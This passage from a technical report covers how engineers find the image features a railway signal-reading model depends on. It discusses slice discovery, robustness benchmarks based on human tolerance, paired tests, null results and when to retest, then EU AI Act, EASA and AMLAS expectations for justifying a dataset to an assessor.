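| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k road scenes | 5.7% | Sharp image, person partly hidden | 22% |
| SETR, Cityscapes street scenes | 1.5% | Adult with dark skin | 10% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 railway scenes | 64% | Young person with dark skin | 100% |

The first result looks odd, because sharp images should be easier. All five of the worst slices for that model include "not blurry", which CLIP assigned less reliably than any other label on these images. Only 48% of the people CLIP labelled as sharp were actually sharp, compared with 71% for "blurry". The denominator of the correction is 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, so the correction multiplies any difference between the two groups by about five. The team estimated each percentage from 60 hand-checked images, so each is uncertain by about six points, and the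 right factor could easily be anywhere from under four to nearly ten. Partial hiding is a more believable weakness, since that label came from the dataset itself.

The 100% error rate for the railway model has a similar problem. The reported gap between this slice and the average implies an error rate of about 110%, which the program presumably capped. Only 42% of the "young" labels were correct on these images. The model may well do poorly on this slice, since the error rate for "young" alone was 87%, but the result doesn't establish that it misses every young person with dark skin. An industrial partner had also trained this model on data that included RailSem19, so these are partly errors on images it had already seen.

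Before searching, the team removed people who took up few pixels, partly because size would otherwise have dominated the results. They also argue that small figures are mostly far away and so matter less for braking. That may be true for a car in town, but trains take much longer to stop, so a railway should include distant people and signals in its search.

### Searching without a list

The search can find weaknesses only along the dimensions that the experts named. Other methods group images that a neural network represents similarly and look for groups with many errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran three of these methods on the CelebA photographs.

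| Method | Images in the worst group | Error rate | Description supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 11,726 | 62% | Several, including "a photo of the vocalist person" |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | None |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | "a photo of a person wearing a hat" |

Spotlight found the group with by far the highest error rate, but an engineer would have to look through the pictures to work out what they had in common. The team tried this for the three groups and found it hard to say what made any of them distinctive. DOMINO's worst group contained 64% of all the classifier's misses, which suggests that DOMINO had mostly grouped errors together without finding a cause. Its fifth group, sports photographs, was more useful. The error rate there was 18%, about three times the average, and the experts had not named sport among their nine dimensions.

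A description can also be wrong. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that most methods take their descriptions from a separate language model, which has no information about how the tested model reached its answers. Their alternative works only on networks that first predict named concepts and then derive the answer from them. For example, a network that reads signals might first predict which lamps are lit and in what colour. The method changes one concept at a time to see which mistakes alter the answer, then groups the errors that share the same mistaken concepts. It explains errors more faithfully, but it again requires a list of concepts.

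*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates the list automatically. A language model proposes possible weaknesses as phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", partly from general knowledge and partly from descriptions of the images. A second model scores how well each object fits the phrase, and the method keeps the phrase if errors become more common as the fit improves. With 102 phrases, it recovered 90% of the weaknesses that experts had identified in a set of object detectors. An earlier method recovered 71% with 3,666 combinations of simple tags. The language model that proposed the phrases also judged what counted as a match, so the percentages are approximate. Whole phrases have an advantage for railways, where "a car's rear light inside the signal's box" is hard to express as separate tags.

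A project can use both kinds of search. Engineers can compare the results of the search with named dimensions with the specification, and use the open-ended search for ideas about what to add to the specification. Neither search can find a weakness in conditions that the images don't contain.

### Changes that people tolerate

Slices are limited to the variation already in the data, but engineers can also alter images deliberately. They then have to decide how large a change the model should withstand. In 2022, Hu and colleagues used people as the standard, so a change to an image that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the model's.

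Hu and colleagues needed a measure of change that works for blur, frost and brightness. Brightening makes objects easier to see in a dark picture but harder to see in a pale one, so they couldn't use the brightness filter's setting. They used an existing formula, visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. Their measure of visual change is 1 − VIF, so it runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for total loss. It is also 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture.

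About 2,000 people saw photographs for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. The researchers tested eight transformations: contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change. For each one, they found the amount of visual change at which people's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount. On ordinary photographs, people tolerated a visual change of up to 0.98 from defocus blur but only 0.48 from random colour changes.

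Within these limits, Hu and colleagues set two requirements. The model's accuracy must not fall, and its answers must stay the same as often as they do when images are barely altered. The second requirement can reveal a shortcut that the first misses. Suppose a model that reads signals relies partly on sharpness to identify red. Blurring the images might make it misread 10 red signals it had read correctly, and correctly read 10 other signals it had mistaken for red. Its accuracy would be unchanged, but 20 of its answers would be different.

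None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for the six models that worked with ordinary photographs, but by up to 8 points for the seven that worked with tiny, low-resolution pictures.

The standard is stricter for models than for people. A small fall in people's accuracy counts as tolerance if the experiment was too small to detect it, while a model passes only if tests show that its accuracy doesn't fall at all. The standard is also lenient in one way, because it compares each model only with its own performance on unaltered images. A model that was right a third of the time before and after the change would pass, so a railway would also need to set a minimum accuracy.

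Two years later, members of the same team repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 7,718 people, showed them images damaged in 14 different ways, and asked them to assign each image to one of 16 categories. No model matched people's accuracy over the whole range of damage, and the gap was widest for blur. But the three best models did better than people on images with heavy noise. All these models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the models a railway could use today would perform.

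People performed equally well with four mathematically different kinds of noise, but the models did not. When noise was heavy, the models performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. An engineer who tests a signal reader with one convenient kind of artificial noise therefore cannot assume that the result holds for noise from a warm image sensor.

A standard based on human tolerance does not cover changes outside the chosen transformations. Hu and colleagues' eight transformations include neither a lamp photographed in its dark phase nor a signal that appears tilted on a banked curve. Their measure of visual change is also unsuitable for tilts and other geometric changes. The test can show that a model relies on the trees behind a signal only if somebody alters the trees. It also sets no requirement for conditions in which people cannot read a signal, such as dense fog, although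 a railway would still want the model to report that the signal is unreadable.

A railway would also need new human data, because drivers look at a signal for longer than a fifth of a second and need to read it from far enough away. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) describes two common measures of how well drivers detect obstacles: the probability of an error and the distance at detection. Either would suit signals better than a test with flashed photographs.

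### Changing one thing at a time

On a test track, engineers can change a real condition, rather than imitate it with a filter, while keeping the rest of the scene fixed. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, drove a car with cameras towards a red saloon and a dummy pedestrian on a Virginia track that can produce artificial rain. They took 1,231 images at distances of 4 to 250 metres. The rain was very heavy, at 64 millimetres an hour.

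They measure the greatest distance at which a model still detects the object reliably. For each distance, they estimate the average and spread of a score that combines the model's confidence with how accurately it locates the object. They then find the greatest distance at which the score is likely enough to exceed a chosen threshold. For one detector, this distance was much shorter in rainy daylight than in clear daylight. A railway could use the same measure to find how far away its model can read a signal, and compare that with a train's stopping distance.

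The comparison between clear and rainy daylight isolates the effect of rain. Both night conditions, with and without street lights, were rainy, so the experiment can measure the effect of darkness in rain but not on a dry night. It also used one track and two objects, and successive images are very similar, so the 1,231 images amount to far fewer independent tests.

Simulation makes it easy to fill in the missing combinations. For *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) varied fog, the height of the sun and objects hiding a stop sign in the driving simulator CARLA. Poor light from fog or a low sun had the greatest effect on the five detectors tested, and bad weather combined with a partly hidden sign was worse than either alone. They checked the results against recordings from a real car,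 but only qualitatively.

They also consider that a condition can change how well the model needs to perform. For a speed of 48 km/h and a one-second reaction time, they calculate a stopping distance of 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. A model may therefore need to read a sign from about twice as far away in rain, even though rain can reduce the distance at which it can read one.

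Engineers must also keep the model's settings fixed across test conditions. Most detectors report an object only when their confidence passes a threshold. If engineers choose a new threshold for each condition, they measure performance that the system won't have in service. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of models for finding missing people from the air, sets each threshold once on clean images and keeps it for all 28 conditions. It also includes a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, because a fixed threshold can exaggerate a failure.

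For a signal reader, the most informative way to test a single factor is to photograph the same signals twice, changing only that factor. Suppose engineers photograph 500 signals with a cool sensor and again with a warm one. The model misreads 20 of them both times, 3 only when the sensor is cool and 12 only when it is warm. The error rates are 4.6% and 6.4%. If the two sets showed different signals, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Because they show the same signals, the comparison depends only on the 15 that the model misread in one set but not the other. If temperature had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 4% of the time.

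Testing one feature at a time can miss effects that occur only when two features are combined, such as a pulsing lamp and a short exposure. An engineer who tried short exposures only with filament lamps, and pulsing lamps only with long exposures, would wrongly conclude that neither feature affects the model. The analysis of the optical path should show which pairs to test.

### What a decision rests on

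A model can give the right answer for a bad reason, and its error rate may not show this until conditions change. Cappi and colleagues suggest applying explanation methods, which estimate the parts of an image that most influenced a decision, to correct runway detections and comparing the results with the tiers their experts drew up. If the model relied on something that should make no difference, such as the colour of the vegetation, they regard this as a bias to remove by changing the data or retraining.

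These methods can reveal when a signal-reading model relies on the trees, but they are much weaker at detecting the shortcuts that worry railway engineers most. A heat map shows which part of the image the model used, but not which property of that part. It would show a bright spot on the lamp whether the model identified red by its colour or by the sharpness of the lamp's edge.

Gannamaneni and colleagues add that such methods explain single decisions, not general weaknesses, and cite research that found them not always robust or consistent. It is therefore safer to treat an explanation as a suggestion and test it by changing the image. If a heat map highlights the trees, engineers can replace the trees and see whether the model's answer changes. If they suspect that the model relies on sharpness, they can blur the lamp without altering its colour.

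### When a test finds no effect

Suppose engineers photograph 300 signals at two sensor temperatures, and the model's answer for each signal is the same at both. The answer could still change for as many as about 1% of all signals. That share could be higher at temperatures outside the range they tested, because image noise can rise sharply above a certain temperature. Preset test levels often cover less than they seem to. Shen and colleagues found that the motion-blur images in a standard benchmark covered only a third of the range of visual change.

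A test with too few examples can't show that a feature has no effect. When Zhang and colleagues tested whether detectors miss "cars occluded severely by trees", they had too few such cars to decide. Engineers can distinguish an acceptably small effect from an inconclusive result by stating beforehand the largest effect they would accept. If that is half a percentage point, an estimated range of −0.2 to +0.3 points shows that the effect is acceptably small. A range of −1 to +3 points also includes zero, but the effect could still be larger than the limit.

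A precise null result does not justify deleting the feature from the specification, because the model may have learned to ignore it only by training on data that cover it. If the dataset contains many fast approaches to red signals, for example, a model can learn that speed does not predict the answer. Without a requirement to include them, the next model may learn to use speed as a shortcut. Training can quickly change how a model responds to a feature. When Shen and colleagues retrained a standard classifier on about 12,000 images, its average accuracy across all levels of one kind of blur rose from 47% to 65%.

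Engineers can test whether the coverage is still needed by training copies of the model without the relevant images and comparing them with copies trained on the full dataset. They need several of each, because copies that differ only in their random seed can react differently to the same change. If the two groups perform equally well on images with the feature, the railway has a reason to stop paying for more of them. It should still keep the images it has, since they cost little to store and the next model will need the same test.

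A null result can therefore change how much effort a project puts into a feature. Deleting the feature requires a reason that doesn't depend on one model, such as the feature having no way to affect the image or become associated with the answer.

### When to look again

Each result applies only to the model, camera and conditions tested. Hu and colleagues place a similar limit on their human data, which engineers can reuse for road scenes only if the images come from the same area and from cameras of the same resolution and quality. Engineers should check again which features a signal reader responds to after any of the following events.

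| Event | Why an earlier result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, even on the same data | Models with equal average accuracy can react differently to blur or low contrast | Error rates by slice and all paired tests |
| New camera, lens, windscreen or image processing | The same scene produces different pixels | Tests of noise, focus, exposure and compression |
| New region or line | Backgrounds and signal types change, and so do the features that occur together | Error rates by slice, and a search without named dimensions |
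| LED lamps replace filament lamps | The light may pulse | Tests of lamp type together with exposure time |
| New speed limits or driving rules | The share of red signals at each speed changes | Error rates on fast approaches to red |
| A misreading that no listed feature explains | The list may be incomplete | The search for candidate features |

Retraining will probably be the most frequent of these events and the easiest to prepare for. If engineers keep the paired photographs from earlier tests and never train on them, they can run every new version of the model on the same pairs within hours. A new camera takes more work, because the old pairs become out of date and somebody has to photograph the signals again.

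## Justifying the choice to an assessor

Before a signal reader goes into service, somebody outside the project has to agree that it is safe enough. On European railways this usually involves an independent assessment body and the authority that authorises the train. These assessors did not see the engineers argue about temperature or stage fast approaches to red signals, so they depend on the engineers' written records. No law or standard gives them a complete list of features to check the engineers' list against. Most rules require applicants to show that their data suit the intended use, and leave them to work out which features that involves.

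### What the law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is the main European law on the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. Datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their intended purpose. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. Developers must examine their design choices, their assumptions about what the data represent, and any gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

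These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the supporting standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were originally due to start. The regulation did not change the quality criteria for datasets.

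Even in 2028, Article 10 will not apply directly to the signal reader, because trains, like cars and aircraft, are in Section B of the Act's list of regulated products. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products, and the EU intends to bring in the requirements through each sector's own rules. The maker of a signal reader therefore has to wait for railway rules that take Article 10 into account. Medical devices are in Section A, where Article 10 applies directly, so the maker of a diagnostic model has a date to prepare for, although the Commission can limit Article 10 if a product's own legislation gives equal protection.

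A railway might have to deal with Article 10 sooner if it wants to test on a working line. The Omnibus added an article that lets member states permit real-world tests of Section B products, under a plan agreed with the authority. These tests are meant to verify that a system meets the Act's main requirements, including those on data.

Railway law already requires a risk assessment for any significant change, and an independent body has to check that assessment. But the law does not cover how to judge a dataset, so an assessor will probably turn to guidance and voluntary standards.

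### Guidance and voluntary standards

Aviation guidance is the most specific about features. In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, expects applicants to define the parameters of the learned component's operational design domain and, where possible, trace each one to the operating conditions of the whole system. Some parameters may have no counterpart at that level. EASA's examples include a camera's brightness and contrast, and blur from vibration. Experts on the system and on the learned component then check whether the parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them are correct and complete.

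Other requirements emerge only once engineers collect data or train a model. EASA expects applicants to pass these "derived" requirements back to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. For example, a bench test might show that a warm sensor produces noisy images at night. The dataset team would then film with a warm camera, but the system's engineers might prefer to keep the camera cool, which they can do only if someone tells them about the noise.

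A railway should be careful about how much it borrows from Issue 2. EASA says it will initially accept components trained on labelled data only below the two highest of aviation's five assurance levels, because experience with the guidance is still limited. Railway signalling requires the highest level on the railway scale. The two scales are not identical, but following Issue 2 would not show that a signal reader is safe enough for that level.

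The rest of the aviation framework is unfinished. In November 2025, EASA published proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for comment, in response to the AI Act. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper and accepted comments until 12 August. Issue 3 adds advanced automation and further AI techniques.

The industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also still a draft. In August 2025 its publishers, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European working group, now gives a target of 31 December 2026, and June 2027 for supporting information and use cases. The standard will be voluntary, but it could gain legal weight if aviation authorities accept it as a way to comply with their rules.

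In December 2024, the international standards body ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. It too is voluntary, and as a "publicly available specification" it is provisional, so ISO must later convert it into a full standard or withdraw it. Abbaspour and colleagues base their dataset framework on it, analysing the hazards that an inadequate dataset could create and setting safety requirements for the data. An assessor can likewise ask which hazard each feature on a list relates to.

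In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a voluntary method that applies to any industry. Developers using it set data requirements under four headings and justify them in writing. The questions below apply these headings to the signal reader.

| AMLAS heading | Question for the signal reader |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the images come from a camera like the one in service, in the same position on the train? |
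| Completeness | Do they cover every listed condition, including a warm sensor at night? |
| Accuracy | Is each label right, including whether a yellow light was steady or blinking? |
| Balance | Are there enough fast approaches to red signals compared with slow ones? |

A dataset can pass all four while lacking a condition that nobody listed, because developers judge completeness against dimensions that they chose themselves.

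An assessor cannot rely on software to settle the question either. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a two-year project by outside contractors, describes tests of methods for judging whether datasets are complete and representative. The contractors identified more than 15 factors that influence these properties, and no method they tried could isolate even some of them. All the methods gave vague information that needed careful expert analysis. The contractors recommend using the operational design domain to guide data collection and the trained model's behaviour to find out what the dataset still needs. A justification written entirely before training can therefore use only the first of these.

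### Parameters that a person can understand

Cappi and colleagues, working from publications about the draft ED-324, report that every parameter of the domain must have a recognised name and be understandable to humans. They take this to mean that each parameter needs a definite type, such as a continuous quantity or a fixed set of categories.

"Understandable" is a much weaker condition than "noticeable". No driver can see that a sensor is at 65 °C or that an exposure lasted one millisecond, but any engineer can understand both. The requirement therefore does not favour the features that drivers talk about, but it does exclude quantities such as a single number in an autoencoder's compressed version of an image, which may correspond to nothing anyone can describe.

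There are good reasons to exclude such quantities from the list. Reviewers must understand the entries to notice that fog is missing. A film crew collecting more data needs a condition it can look for, such as rain at night, rather than a value of the autoencoder's seventeenth number. Railway staff need to know when to stop using the system, and they can act on a limit such as "visibility below 200 metres". Retraining the autoencoder could also change what its seventeenth number represents, whereas a temperature in degrees would keep its meaning.

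But a model may still depend on patterns that nobody can name, as in the experiment where a network learned to recognise cats from changes that people cannot see. A dataset can satisfy every entry on a list that people understand and still not vary such a pattern enough. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a closely related problem and is one of the foundations of ED-324.

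They give the example of a take-off component whose specified speed range ends at Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during take-off, so the recorded speed would be out of range and the omission would become apparent as soon as the system was used. They use "novelty" for a case that is harder to detect, in which every listed parameter is within its range but the data would fall outside the domain if the list included one more parameter. A train running at an ordinary speed in ordinary weather, with an overheated sensor whose temperature nobody monitors, could be such a case. Engineers can fix that case by adding sensor temperature to the list, but they can't add a pattern that has no name.

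Cappi and colleagues describe another rule that could widen the gap if engineers applied it too strictly. Under the draft standard, engineers should trace the domain to the dataset and back, partly to eliminate undesirable data. An image with an odd reflection from the cab window may not match any listed parameter. Deleting it would make the dataset tidier but remove variation that nobody had thought to specify. Engineers should keep such images unless they have reason to believe the condition cannot occur in service.

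The requirement is right for the list itself, but meeting it is no evidence that the model depends only on what the list contains. Engineers can often control an unnamed pattern by specifying its cause. For example, few people could describe the traces that compression leaves in an image, but anyone can specify the compression settings. There are three partial remedies for the remaining patterns, whose causes nobody suspects.

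Engineers can use a program to measure properties of the images themselves, such as contrast, sharpness and noise, without knowing what caused them. If images in service are noisier than any in the dataset, the engineers learn that the dataset is missing something before they know what it is. This works only for the properties they chose to measure.

They can also record ordinary journeys with the camera that the railway will use in service, so that the dataset includes conditions that nobody listed. If such a condition occurs on 2% of journeys, about 8 of 393 independent journeys would include it, and the chance of missing it entirely is about 1 in 2,800. However, 8 journeys may be too few for the model to learn from. If the condition occurs on only 0.1% of journeys, the chance of missing it entirely is 67%, so these recordings offer little protection against rare conditions.

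The third remedy is monitoring in service, which EASA's Issue 2 requires for a learned component. A monitor that checks speed, visibility and other listed parameters against their ranges cannot detect a novel input whose values are all in range. A neural network trained to recognise unusual images might detect it, but Christensen and colleagues point out that such a detector would need its own training, safety assurance and operational design domain.

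Where a railway's interlocking keeps an electronic log, a computer can also compare each of the signal reader's readings with the state that the interlocking had commanded. This would reveal misreadings whatever their cause, but only after they happened. The railway should therefore first run the signal reader alongside a driver, without letting it control the train.

### A record of each decision

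Assessors need to see how the engineers reached each decision, including decisions to leave a feature out. The record below shows their reasoning for four features. All the values and results are illustrative.

| Feature | Source of the candidate | Suspected mechanism | Decision | Range | Check | Evidence after training | Review trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train speed | Drivers | Vibration blurs the image; slow trains meet more red signals | Cover, but do not use as an input | 0 to 160 km/h, with 300 fast approaches to red kept for testing | Speedometer, within 2 km/h | No misreadings in the 300 fast approaches | New speed limits or driving rules |
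| Contrast change | Drivers and camera analysis | Automatic exposure lags at tunnel exits | Cover | Light level rises 10 to 1,000 times within a second | Light sensor; at least 200 exits with a signal in view | 9 of 200 signals misread half a second after the exit, 1 of the same 200 two seconds after | New camera or exposure settings |
| Temperature | Camera analysis | A warm sensor adds noise in the dark | Cover sensor temperature; record air temperature | −10 to 70 °C at the sensor | Camera's own reading, within 2 °C; at least 30 night recordings per 20° band | Of 500 signals, 12 misread only with a warm sensor, 3 only with a cool one | New camera, or computing moved inside it |
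| Phase of the moon | Published example | A full moon brightens the background | Leave out, because light level covers it | None | Anyone can calculate it from time and position | None needed | Model receives more than the boxed signal |

Each row also needs a date, the version of the model tested and the name of the person who made the decision. With that information, an assessor can challenge individual entries. The speed result, for example, is weaker than it looks, because the true error rate could still be about 1%. The test would probably expose a model that relied heavily on the link between slow trains and red signals, but it is far from showing that the model is safe at high speed.

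The contrast result has a different flaw. At 160 km/h the train travels 67 metres between the two images, so the signal is larger in the second one and easier to read. Distance, rather than the tunnel, may therefore have caused some of the nine misreadings. The engineers could test this by comparing the first image with images of signals at the same distance on open track.

The engineers can use the temperature result to justify keeping sensor temperature on the list. The requirement is also derived, and the record should show that they reported it to the system's safety team. Leaving out the test for the moon is acceptable because the reason does not depend on any particular model.

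### Signs of a weak justification

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions that an authority could ask applicants, such as how they selected and labelled their datasets and whether their evidence covers abnormal conditions. To check whether the engineers chose the right features, an assessor can begin with the list of features. If it contains only familiar terms for weather and lighting, such as rain, fog, snow, day and night, it could have been written for human drivers. The assessor can then ask the engineers to name a feature that no driver would have mentioned, because engineers who cannot name one probably consulted only drivers.

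As another quick test, the assessor can pick a few entries from the camera's data sheet, such as exposure time, operating temperature and compression, and look for each one in the record. If none of them appears, the engineers probably never analysed the sensor. They would also struggle to claim that they followed EASA's guidance, which names several properties of the camera image.

The record should also list the excluded features and the reasons for excluding them. If it lists none, the engineers either searched too narrowly or dropped features without writing down why. The reasons have to be specific enough to check, so "Not considered relevant" is not enough. "The line has only filament lamps" is a good reason to leave out flicker, because the assessor can compare it with the railway's maintenance plans.

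Finally, the assessor can check from the dates of changes whether the list was revised after the engineers first trained a model. Cappi and colleagues expect testing to reveal shortcomings in a dataset, such as too few images of certain airports. An unchanged list may still be sound if the tests confirmed it, but then the column for evidence after training will contain their results. If that column is empty, the railway is still relying on the guesses it made before it had a model.
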